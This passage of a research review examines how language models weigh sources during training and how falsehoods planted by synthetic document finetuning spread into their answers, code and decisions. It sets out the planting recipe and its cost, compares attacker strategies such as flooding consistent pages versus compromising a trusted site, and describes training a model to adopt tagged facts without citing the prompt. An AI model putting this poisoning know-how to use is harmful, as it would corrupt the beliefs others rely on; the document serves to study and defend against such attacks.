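Selective trust appeared with both word orders, so the model doesn't seem to need a readable record of the tag. The linear probe's failure to find the tag makes it unlikely that, in the standard experiment, the model looks up an alias's tag to determine whether to use the definition. It also makes it unlikely that the model works out whether the definition was true, because the tag and the truth always matched in stage 1. However, a linear probe could miss information stored in a more complicated form.

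Probes can sometimes recover how a model acquired a fact. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of questions and answers about people under aliases, one set after another. Probes could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people the probes had not been trained on. After extra finetuning, the model itself could correctly report about 80% of the time which of two training stages an alias came from. It is unknown whether models use this information when they answer ordinary questions. But the result makes the failure of the tag probes more informative, since similar probes can detect something as subtle as the order of training.

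A weaker version of selective retrieval is still possible. The model may always search where it stores trusted definitions and retrieve only noise when an alias has no definition there. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this plausible, but they don't see why the probes would then fail to distinguish a real definition from noise.

This hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why the unfamiliar third tag did better than the reliable one when the model had to name people. It is hard to see why a new string would lead the model to store a definition among the trusted ones. When the researchers trained on all the data together, the reliable tag did better than the new one, but they couldn't explain the original result.

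### Tags as words, and sources as suspects

The simplest description of the tag experiment mentioned earlier is that the tags came to mean "this is true" and "this is false". This doesn't explain how the tags affect the model's later answers, which could happen through gradient alignment or selective retrieval.

The abduction explanation requires more of the model, which would have to infer that a source is reliable from the training answers' repeated agreement with it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* proposes this explanation but tests abduction only on invented chatbots, with mixed results.

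The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots, without examples of the chatbots' replies. One chatbot, Pangolin, always answers in German. They then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German and asked the model its name. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% without those replies. But it failed to identify the other two chatbots this way, and GPT-4o mini showed no convincing evidence of the ability.

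In this experiment the examples were in the prompt, not spread over many training updates. A second experiment came closer to how a model would learn about sources, because it finetuned GPT-4o to use more and more words beginning with a vowel, as a chatbot called Axolotl does. A model that had already trained on the chatbots' descriptions picked up the habit faster, reaching a level after four rounds of finetuning that an ordinary GPT-4o reached after seven. It also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but less often in later rounds.

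Even when the model succeeds with Pangolin, it may not be reasoning. It might infer the rule "answers in German" and then recall which chatbot follows it. Or training might have placed the name and the behaviour so close together in the model's internal representations that German text leads the model directly to the name. Similarly, a model could favour TechNews because it has inferred that TechNews is reliable, or because it associates TechNews's wording with correct answers.

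### Grouping truthful authors together

Real documents have no random tags, but reliable authors may have other things in common. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that a model has to imitate many authors. To predict what the BBC will write about vaccines, it helps to know how the BBC writes and what it tends to claim. If truthful authors share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, the model can group them into a "truthful persona". It can then predict that an author in this group will also be truthful on a new subject.

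Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, using questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe on the model's activations as it read a question could predict whether its answer would be truthful. The probe scored about 65% on F1, a standard measure, which was modestly better than random guessing. Since the model had not yet answered, the probe may have picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

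The researchers then finetuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. According to an automatic grader, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Finetuning on false answers reduced it to 10%. Human graders were stricter, but the share they judged truthful also rose, from 32% to 58%. On a separate set of misconceptions, however, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Some of the larger gain may come from quirks of the original questions, to which "no" is often the right answer.

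The most direct evidence comes from artificial arithmetic, where Joshi and colleagues could control who told the truth. They invented operators that each had a true and a false meaning. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. They began each equation with a label for its author and trained small models from scratch on these equations.

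In one dataset, some authors used the true meanings of the operators nearly all the time and others hardly ever did. In another, each author was right about a different mix of operators, so no group was truthful overall. The researchers then tested the models on authors whose training equations had covered only three of the four operators. The model trained on the first dataset predicted that a truthful author would be right about the fourth operator and an untruthful author would be wrong. The model trained on the second gave false answers even for the most truthful author, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about that operator.

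Probes showed that the model computed both answers before selecting one. For the most truthful author, the probes could read the true answer from the activations 100% of the time and the false answer 79% of the time, compared with 46% and 24% for unrelated control answers. If large models work the same way, a model that doesn't repeat an unreliable author's claim may still have that claim stored in its weights.

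The authors in this experiment had explicit labels, so it resembles the tag experiment more than the web. The persona hypothesis needs an extra step to explain the tag experiment, because the test questions had no tag. The model would have to group the writer of the answers with the reliable source, perhaps because the two had agreed throughout stage 1.

A shared style may not be necessary. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random, with no stylistic clues to tell them apart. The models first memorised the facts and then, much later in training, learned to represent whether the first statement was true. They used this to adjust how confidently they predicted the true answer in the second. Llama 3, a much larger model, responded to context similarly.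 After two false sentences, it gave the correct ending of a third less than a quarter of the probability it gave after two true ones.

### Predictions for a planted falsehood

Most of these explanations predict that a model is more likely to learn a falsehood written in a trusted style than one written in a distrusted style. They differ in what they propose happens inside the model and what could change it afterwards.

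| Explanation | What it suggests about a falsehood in a trusted style |
|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | Each update on it changes related answers more, so the advantage exists from the start of training on it. |
| Selective retrieval | The model stores it among trusted statements. In a distrusted style, the model might store it too but seldom use it. |
| Tags as "true" and "false" | The model learns it as an assertion. In a distrusted style, it might count as a denial and make the false answer less likely than if the model had never seen it. |
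| Abduction | The model accepts it as long as the source's other claims hold up. |
| Persona | The model repeats it when it answers as a truthful author would, and less when the prompt suggests an unreliable one. |
| True statements occurring together | Accurate statements around it matter, even without a trusted style. |

After training a model on "asdfgh qwe Curie", researchers could ask about qwe both in a plain question and in a text that begins with the unreliable tag. If the model named Curie only with the tag, it must have stored the definition without normally using it. This would favour selective retrieval or personas over the explanation that the definition changed the weights little beyond what reciting it requires.

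Another experiment would change a source's reputation after the model had learned its claims. Researchers could train the model on new questions whose answers contradict definitions carrying the formerly reliable tag, without mentioning bgn again. If the model had inferred that the source was reliable and still relied on that inference, it should become less likely to treat bgn as Darwin. Gradient alignment alone predicts no such change, because the update on bgn has already happened. Since models also forget during further training, the experiment would need a comparison group of definitions from another source, learned at the same time.

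Researchers could separate the effects of style and accuracy by planting the same false claim in four kinds of document, formal or casual, with the surrounding statements either true or false. If the model groups authors by how they write, a formal style should do the most to help it learn the claim. If the model instead learns the claim best when the surrounding statements are true, whatever the style, an attacker would gain more from making the rest of the page accurate than from imitating an encyclopedia.

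## Do models trust authoritative-looking documents in more realistic training?

The evidence for selective trust is much weaker with realistic documents than with random tags. When Slocum and colleagues trained a large chat model on documents containing false claims, it made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Other experiments have found a modest preference for formal writing. Agreement among the documents seems to matter more than the institutions they cite or how formal they are.

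### How synthetic document finetuning works

Slocum and colleagues planted each claim by synthetic document finetuning, which has five steps:

1. Write a background story, several paragraphs long, about a world in which the claim is true.
2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the claim, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, and then think of specific documents of each type.
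3. Have the model write each document, then criticise and revise it.
4. Put a short marker at the start of every document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Finetune the target model to predict the text of the mixture, as in pretraining.

For each claim, the researchers normally trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens each, for a total of about 20 million, and cost about $80 per claim to generate.

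One of the planted claims is that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. In the background story, an invented economist made the discovery, an "Oxford Financial Mathematics Institute" analysed 14 million trades, and a Stanford neuroscientist contributed brain scans. A background story can also include answers to awkward questions about a claim's consequences, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

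The marker and the web pages are included because, without them, the model sometimes brought up the claim in answers to only distantly related questions. The loss excludes the marker, so the model learns to discuss the claim after seeing the marker but not to write the marker.

This setup is closer to real training than the tag experiment, because the model is large and the documents look like ordinary pages. It is still artificial, since half of the training documents promote a single claim.

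### Changing who makes the claim

To test whether apparent credibility matters, Slocum and colleagues had Claude rewrite their finished documents in four ways, with as few other changes as possible. The first version replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones. The second used believable invented names, and the third removed all affiliations and signs of credibility. The fourth kept the names but replaced technical language with lay language.

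The choice of names did not affect how far the model adopted the claim. Rewriting the documents in lay language lowered belief on some tests, especially one in which the model reads the full true and false stories and chooses the more likely one. Those stories are highly technical, so they may have been less familiar to a model trained on plain-language documents. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so it is unclear whether belief fell because the documents sounded less authoritative, shared less vocabulary with the test or contained less detail.

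A related experiment started with poor documents, which sometimes contradicted the background story, supported the claim only vaguely and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude revised them with a different aim each time. Belief rose substantially when Claude made the documents more consistent with the story or more direct in stating its content, but much less when it made them more realistic.

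The credibility test may have missed a small effect. Models trained on only 10,000 documents already showed strong belief in the more plausible claims on the simpler tests. Even if a famous name made each document slightly more persuasive, training on 40,000 documents might have left little room for the difference to show. A test with a few hundred documents would be more sensitive.

The researchers also changed who was named in the text, not who published it. Plenty of unreliable pages cite famous universities, so in real training data such names may be a poor guide to accuracy. If so, there would be little reason for a model to learn more from documents that contain them.

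### Documents that admit they are false

Slocum and colleagues also tried to make the documents less credible by adding a disclaimer to the top of each one. The shortest version warned that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. Another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

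The disclaimers reduced belief only in egregious claims, such as the one about gravity. They had little or no effect on more plausible falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. When the researchers asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models detected the disclaimers and easily identified the documents as false. A model can therefore identify a document as false when reading it and still come to believe its claims when trained on it.

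Even without disclaimers, the original Llama model rated most of the synthetic documents as highly artificial. Training on them changed its answers anyway.

A warning did work when the researchers trained a model on conversations instead of documents, and began each one by telling the model that the claim was false but that it must pretend the claim was true. When they later removed this instruction, the model did not treat the claim as true. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers, which fits the persona explanation discussed earlier.

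Another possible reason is that the instruction contained the whole false story, so the model could predict the replies by reading it and had less to store in its weights. This can't fully explain the result, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the story but did not stop the model from believing plausible claims. A similar instruction to pretend, placed above ordinary documents, reduced belief but did not eliminate it.

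### A modest preference for formal writing

Style seems to matter more when two accounts conflict. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. They described each person in ten short biographies, five in one style and five in another, with different details in each style. After finetuning the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on these biographies, they compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of the two sets of details. A model with no preference would favour each style 50% of the time.

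| Comparison | How often the model favoured the style named first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media or novel | 50.2% |

The preference varied widely by type of fact. The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. When the researchers rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the model still favoured the newspaper version 64.8% of the time on average, so it wasn't simply favouring text that resembled the test. A Pythia model of similar size favoured newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time, and among Pythia models this preference grew with size.

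The novel-style sentences were also wordier. One that gives a birth date begins "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803". Some of the preference may therefore be for direct statements, which also worked better in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

Li and colleagues also added neutrally written biographies of some of the people, each supporting either the newspaper's or the novel's account. When the biographies supported newspapers and novels equally often, the model no longer preferred newspapers, even for people without an added biography. When nine out of ten supported the novels, the model came to prefer novels. Directness can't explain these changes. They show that a preference from pretraining can change quickly when the new data doesn't favor the same source.

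The same method created new preferences. The researchers attributed biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers, and the model came to favour whichever group agreed more often with the neutral biographies. It could do this even when the sources differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. The preference took about ten passes through the data to level off.

These results come from older models and short biographies built from templates. Li and colleagues didn't test whether source preferences form the same way during pretraining because they considered such a test too expensive.

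### Falsehoods that agree with one another

If formal writing gives a claim only a small advantage, a model might still resist falsehoods because they fit badly with the rest of its training data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours correct answers when nothing about the source sets them apart. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In the other, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

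The usual way to measure a model's preference is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This can be misleading. Suppose a model assigns 50% to the correct solution and splits the other 50% equally among 12 wrong ones. Each wrong solution gets about 4%, so the correct one is more probable in every comparison, even though the wrong solutions together are just as probable as the correct one.

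Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his error generator could produce:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)]

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions there were.

| Weights in the model | Share for the correct solution against random errors | Share against one consistent false rule |
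|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million weights, the model had a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors. The usual pairwise test gave 87.4%, which made the preference look about four times as large. The low figures for smaller models don't show that they preferred errors, because small models assign some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. On a related set of problems with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct solution only 64.1% of the probability.

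Models of every size failed to favour the correct solution over the one that followed the consistent false rule. They preferred the correct solution slightly less than 50% of the time because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When the solutions were the same length, models preferred the correct one between 46.7% and 49.3% of the time.

An early version of the paper explained this by compression. It argued that a model can store one false rule compactly but has to memorise random errors one by one, so training should favour the truth more strongly as the falsehoods become harder to compress. Krestnikov has since withdrawn the experiments as evidence for this. When he replaced one false rule with two and chose between them at random, the pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%, but the share for the correct solution barely moved, from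 47.9% to 47.8%. The pairwise score rose because the same total probability of a false answer was split between two answers. Making a single false rule more complicated, by having it store up to 64 numbers, didn't increase the correct solution's share either.

The simplest rule in that experiment was an exception to the main finding. It was a single consistent rule, yet the correct solution had a share of 55.6% at 86 million weights, so consistency alone doesn't guarantee that a falsehood will compete equally with the truth. The rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov doesn't know whether this explains the result.

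In larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the result depended on whether the model could learn which error to expect. The correct solution's share was about 55% against unpredictable errors and 50% against errors that followed one consistent rule. It fell to about 44% when a digit in the problem determined which error appeared. Even then, the correct solution was more likely than the error that the digit selected.

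Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by consistently replacing names, such as France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo. Models trained on equal numbers of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true version in only 46% to 49% of pairs. In the mathematical data, the model's preference for a consistent false rule depended heavily on how often the rule appeared. The model preferred the false rule in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed it, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

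None of these documents had a source, so the experiments don't measure selective trust. They suggest that, at least in small models, a falsehood can compete with the truth without a respected source if enough documents state it consistently. A large pretrained model has other knowledge that may make a false claim seem implausible.

### Judging sources in the prompt

Many tests of whether models trust reliable sources put the documents in the prompt. They show that models can often tell good sources from bad ones but don't always act on the difference.

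In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave models that can read images screenshots of news articles that differed only in the newspaper's name, and asked whether each was a credible, trustworthy news source. In one model, the odds of "yes" over "no" were about 550 to 1 for *The New York Times*, and the odds of "no" over "yes" were about 100 to 1 for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of eight outlets largely agreed with professional ratings, though it overrated the *Daily Mail*. A respected name could outweigh warning signs in the article itself, but one would expect the name to count heavily because the question was about the source.

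Source names had much less influence when the question was about a fact. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for a number, told them that a news site gave a different one, and asked again. When two sites were compared, the more reliable one changed the model's answer more only 51% to 52% of the time. Larger and newer models were no better at this. When the models were asked to rate the sites first, their ratings agreed moderately with those of experts (a correlation of 0.41), but their answers only partly followed their own ratings.

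Models do distinguish between broader kinds of source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that a wrong answer changes a model's answer far more often when the prompt attributes it to an expert or reference work than when the user states it as a personal belief.

*The SMeL Test* shows that the result can depend heavily on whether a better source is available. When the only relevant document was a piece of fan fiction, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, both now well over a year old, used its answer 99.8% of the time, despite being told to ignore untrustworthy sources. When an article in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contradicted the fan fiction, GPT-4o failed to give the encyclopedia's answer 24.3% of the time and o3 only 2.8%.

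More recent models made a similar mistake with statistics. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source sometimes supported its estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error about 50 times too small for a sample of 2,400 customers.

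When the models reviewed that claim alone, they caught the error at least 95% of the time, though most rarely caught a subtler one about marketing. In the conversation, they largely accepted the fabricated figures. Adding valid statistics to a description of a sound method made a source more influential, and adding impossible ones increased its influence about 74% as much. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed that the margin was suspiciously small but still gave the source significant weight. Telling the models exactly what to check made some more sceptical, but those models also trusted valid statistics less.

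None of these experiments changes the model's weights, so they don't measure how much it learns from a source in training. Nobody asks a model during training whether a document is reliable, and the disclaimer experiments show that a model's judgment of a document doesn't always match what it learns from it.

Post-training also changes how models treat sources in a prompt. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that before post-training, a suggestion from someone described as unreliable influenced models about as much as merely mentioning the answer. After post-training, models discounted such suggestions slightly. Some model families also gave much more weight to a professor's suggestions, but the Llama 3.1 family did not. A chat model may therefore have developed its caution about sources after absorbing most of its knowledge.

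### Why the findings differ

In the main tag experiment, the tags matched the truth perfectly, but in the credibility test, documents that cited famous institutions were no more accurate than the others, so any extra trust in them had to come from pretraining. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their models readily learned to prefer sources with a good record in the new data. GPT-3's choice between the two invented news outlets showed that the record need not be perfect.

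Pretraining must leave some preferences, though, because Llama 2 favoured formal styles before anyone gave it a reason to. Models may learn more from style than from names because, as *The SMeL Test* points out, pretraining documents usually come without information about their source. Liao and Cao's results also suggest that the kind of name matters. An outlet's name, logo or web domain could override the content of an article, but a named author or an appeal to authority in the text did not. Slocum and colleagues changed names within the text, so their result is only weak evidence of what would happen if every document carried the address of a trusted website.

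Unlike the tagged statements, real documents also differ in subject, length, vocabulary, layout and many other features. Any of these may be a better guide to accuracy than the people a document cites. With so many features, the effect of any one can be hard to detect.

The experiments also differ in how much the model had already learned. In the second stage of the tag experiment, nothing contradicted the definitions of the new aliases, so even a small difference in learning could affect the answers. Most of Slocum and colleagues' claims contradicted something Llama had learned before. A false claim's plausibility under the original model explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well the claim took hold. Variation that large could easily hide a small effect of the source.

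The experiments also measured different things. Li and colleagues trained one model on two competing accounts, so a slight advantage could determine which account the model assigned the higher probability. Slocum and colleagues planted one account at a time and measured how often the model used it. A formal style could make an account the more probable one in 60% of close cases and still make no visible difference to a claim that the model would have absorbed anyway.

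### An experiment that would decide

A better test would combine realistic documents like those of Slocum and colleagues with sources whose accuracy the researchers control. The researchers could have language models write varied pages for a few hundred invented websites, with the site's name and address at the top of each page. Some sites would be right 95% of the time, some 75% and some 50%, and other documents in the training data would show which claims were correct.

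Each site would then publish new claims about invented subjects. Some claims would be uncontested, while others would conflict with an equally plausible claim on another site. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) uses conflicts like these to isolate the effect of credibility in the prompt. The researchers would vary formal style and famous names independently of each site's record, and publish each claim on anywhere from one page to 1,000. They would then ask the model about the claims without mentioning the sites.

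The most useful result would be the number of pages on an unreliable site needed to change the model's answers as much as one page on a reliable site does. If two are enough, an attacker would usually find it easier to publish more pages than to get into a trusted site. If it takes 500, a single falsified encyclopedia page would be a much more serious threat. The experiment should include at least one model trained from scratch, because finetuning can't show whether the same number holds in pretraining.

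## How far does a planted falsehood spread through a model's answers and decisions?

A planted falsehood can affect code, cost estimates and advice on related subjects, and a model trained on it may defend it in an argument. But it spreads unevenly. In one set of experiments, models that nearly always preferred a false capital city in a direct test acted on the falsehood in only a minority of decisions. Other models preferred the true capital in the direct test and still made wrong decisions.

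### Measuring belief depth

Suppose a model has trained on documents claiming that cakes should bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. Asking it for the right temperature shows only whether it can repeat the claim. Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how closely such a claim behaves like the rest of the model's knowledge. To measure it, they tested whether the model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it indirectly, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

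They planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them into four classes by plausibility. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The table shows the results for synthetic document finetuning.

| Class | Example | Does the model use it in related tasks? | Does it survive challenge? | Can a probe tell it from true claims? |
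|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually | Usually | No |
| Events before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | Usually | For 2 of 5 claims |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Often not | Yes |

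The researchers also tried putting each claim in the prompt and, separately, editing the model's weights directly with AlphaEdit, which treats part of the weights as a lookup table. AlphaEdit takes the model's activation at the end of a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" and changes the weights so that this activation leads to "450F". Since AlphaEdit handles only short statements, the researchers broke each false story into many edits.

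### Using the claim in other tasks

For the cake claim, the practical tasks included writing code for a smart oven and building a recipe webpage. Other questions were about consequences, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. The most indirect questions required rough estimates. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, the model had to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

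Prompting and synthetic documents both spread planted falsehoods well. Egregious claims spread less, although the false law of gravity still affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Direct editing mostly failed. An edited model often picked up one consequence of a claim without the rest of the false account, and more edits did not reliably help.

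The results for events after the training cutoff look better than they should, because the original model already found the planted claims plausible. Those claims denied surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria.

The planted claim spread further when the training documents were more varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts generated them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single story did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but they used the claim much less in indirect tasks. Someone who spreads one story in slightly different words might therefore change a model's direct answer without much affecting its other work.

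Although the documents were all in English, the finetuned models gave the false answers just as often when the researchers asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

### Holding on to the claim under pressure

Prompted models often gave up a claim when told to scrutinise it or when a second model argued against it, while models finetuned on documents usually kept it. Directly edited models did badly under the same pressure. The finetuned models sometimes tried to persuade the other model by citing evidence from the invented story, and they usually missed the error when asked to criticise a passage containing the claim.

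The models' belief in the egregious claims was fragile. For example, the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Pretence doesn't explain the finetuned models' answers well. An ordinary Llama model told to pretend that a claim was true gave the false answer to simple questions, but often abandoned it when told to scrutinise its reasoning. The finetuned models were much more likely to keep giving the false answer under the same scrutiny.

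Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions. In one case, the model still recommended 450 °F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning, in which it noted that 350 °F was common advice but rejected it.

The model switched between the planted falsehood and the truth while reasoning at most 10% of the time. It tended to switch to the truth on egregious claims and to the falsehood on plausible ones. Beyond 1,200 tokens it mostly repeated itself, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that can reason productively for much longer. Slocum and colleagues also point out that developers may not have trained models to question their own factual beliefs, but could in future.

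Larger models also adopted the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, across several model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights.

### What the claim looks like inside the model

The researchers trained a linear probe on the model's internal activations to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the planted claims. With both prompting and synthetic documents, the probe usually classed the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, though egregious claims were again the exception.

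They also tried a harder test, in which the probe could learn from examples of planted claims. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, added 20 unplanted claims, and trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects before testing it on the last. This probe caught most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

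A probe that can pick out a planted claim may be detecting traces of the odd training documents rather than the model's disbelief. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement was.

### Can training make prompted claims go deeper?

In all these tests, the prompted models had no special training in how to treat their prompts. Sutradhar and Roger gave Qwen3-8B such training, using the tagged documents described earlier. The model learned to use new false facts placed in the tag, usually without citing the prompt.

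The researchers then added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that meet some standard. The model answered questions about a tagged false fact, and a second model read the whole response, including the reasoning. The reward was 1 if the response treated the fact as true and never named the tag or the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise.

The effect carried over to other kinds of questions. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the results were close to those of models trained on documents about that one fact. On practical tasks, the model still cited the prompt more often. The researchers also told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the tagged fact. The original model stuck to the fact in 0.6% of these conversations, compared with 47% after the document training and 55% after reinforcement learning. Claims trained directly into the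 weights persisted even more often.

The reward penalised any mention of the tag, so the model might have learned only to avoid mentioning it. To check, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a model's internal state favours, including words it never writes. They counted terms such as "false" or "mistaken" among the ten most favoured words just after the model had read the tag. The original model averaged 0.53 such terms for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. After the document training, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010.

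So the model no longer showed this sign of rejecting false facts in the tag, even before reinforcement learning. The earlier finding that prompted claims are shallow therefore applies to models without this training. A developer can change that by training the model, but a stranger who can only write text for it to read cannot. The method may work less well on larger models. After the document training, the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.6 adopted the tagged facts about 90% of the time, but it adopted them without citing the prompt no more than 20% of the time.

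### Where the spread stops, and where it goes too far

Other experiments found less spread to related subjects. The blog post *what happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to follow three egregious claims, including the one about cakes, in two smaller Llama models. In the 8-billion-weight model, the probe's probability for the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the average for 20 related statements that should have become more likely fell from 0.47 to 0.45. In the 3-billion-weight model, the average for related statements rose by 0.27.

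*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, reports a similar limit. Synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not their behaviour on practical tasks or loosely related questions. The difference from the cake results may be partly because a baking temperature goes straight into an oven's code, whereas a fact about factory farming rarely dictates how to do a task.

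Planted falsehoods can also affect a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original Qwen3-8B put the probability at 0.8% on average, while models finetuned on documents about a single false fact put it at 34.3%. The models' confidence in real things barely changed.

The probes in *what happens when you train models on false facts* also separated ordinary true and false statements less clearly after the models were trained on false claims. Training on mathematics also weakened this separation, but training on neutral conversations did not, so a change of subject matter can have a similar effect.

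### Guessing a capital from a model's answers

A model's advice and cost estimates depend on many things besides one fact, so it is hard to measure how much a false answer changed them. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, designed a game in which only the model's answers can change a decision. They trained models on repeated statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A simple program then had to pick the capital of France from eight cards, using the model's yes-or-no answers to seven questions.

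Here is a board that follows their rules. Each question asks whether the capital of France is one of four cities, and the eighth card, Lima, is in none of the groups.

| Cities in the question | Answer if the capital is Paris | Answer if it is Berlin | A mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Rome, Tokyo, Madrid | Yes | No | No |
| Berlin, Cairo, Tokyo, Madrid | No | Yes | Yes |
| Oslo, Cairo, Rome, Madrid | No | No | No |
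| Paris, Berlin, Cairo, Rome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, Oslo, Cairo, Tokyo | Yes | No | Yes |
| Berlin, Oslo, Rome, Tokyo | No | Yes | No |
| Paris, Berlin, Oslo, Madrid | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The program chooses the card whose correct answers differ least from the model's. Any two cards differ on four questions, so one mistake doesn't change its choice. If the model answers as though the capital is Paris but gets one question wrong, Paris has one mismatch and every other city has at least three. If the model follows Berlin on three of the four questions that separate the two cities, the program chooses Berlin. With the mixed answers in the last column, Paris, Berlin and Cairo all have two mismatches, and the program breaks the tie by how confident the model was in each answer. It could then choose Cairo, even though nobody had told the model that Cairo was the capital of France.

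The researchers did not ask the model to write "yes" or "no". They calculated

p = σ(½[ℓ(S) − ℓ(Sᶜ)])

where S is the group of four cities in the question, Sᶜ is the other four, and ℓ is the log probability of the word "true" minus that of "false". The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" if p is at least one half. Subtracting the second group cancels out any general tendency to prefer "true".

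They compared these decisions with a direct probe, which tested whether the model gave the true or the false capital a higher probability after openings such as "The capital of France is". They trained each model on 1,000 false statements per chosen country, and a matched control on 1,000 true ones instead. Neither was trained on any text about the game. In the table, each arrow points from the control's result to the result for the model trained on false statements.

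| Model | False capital preferred on the direct probe | False card chosen in the game | True card chosen in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
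| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear, 48 billion | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

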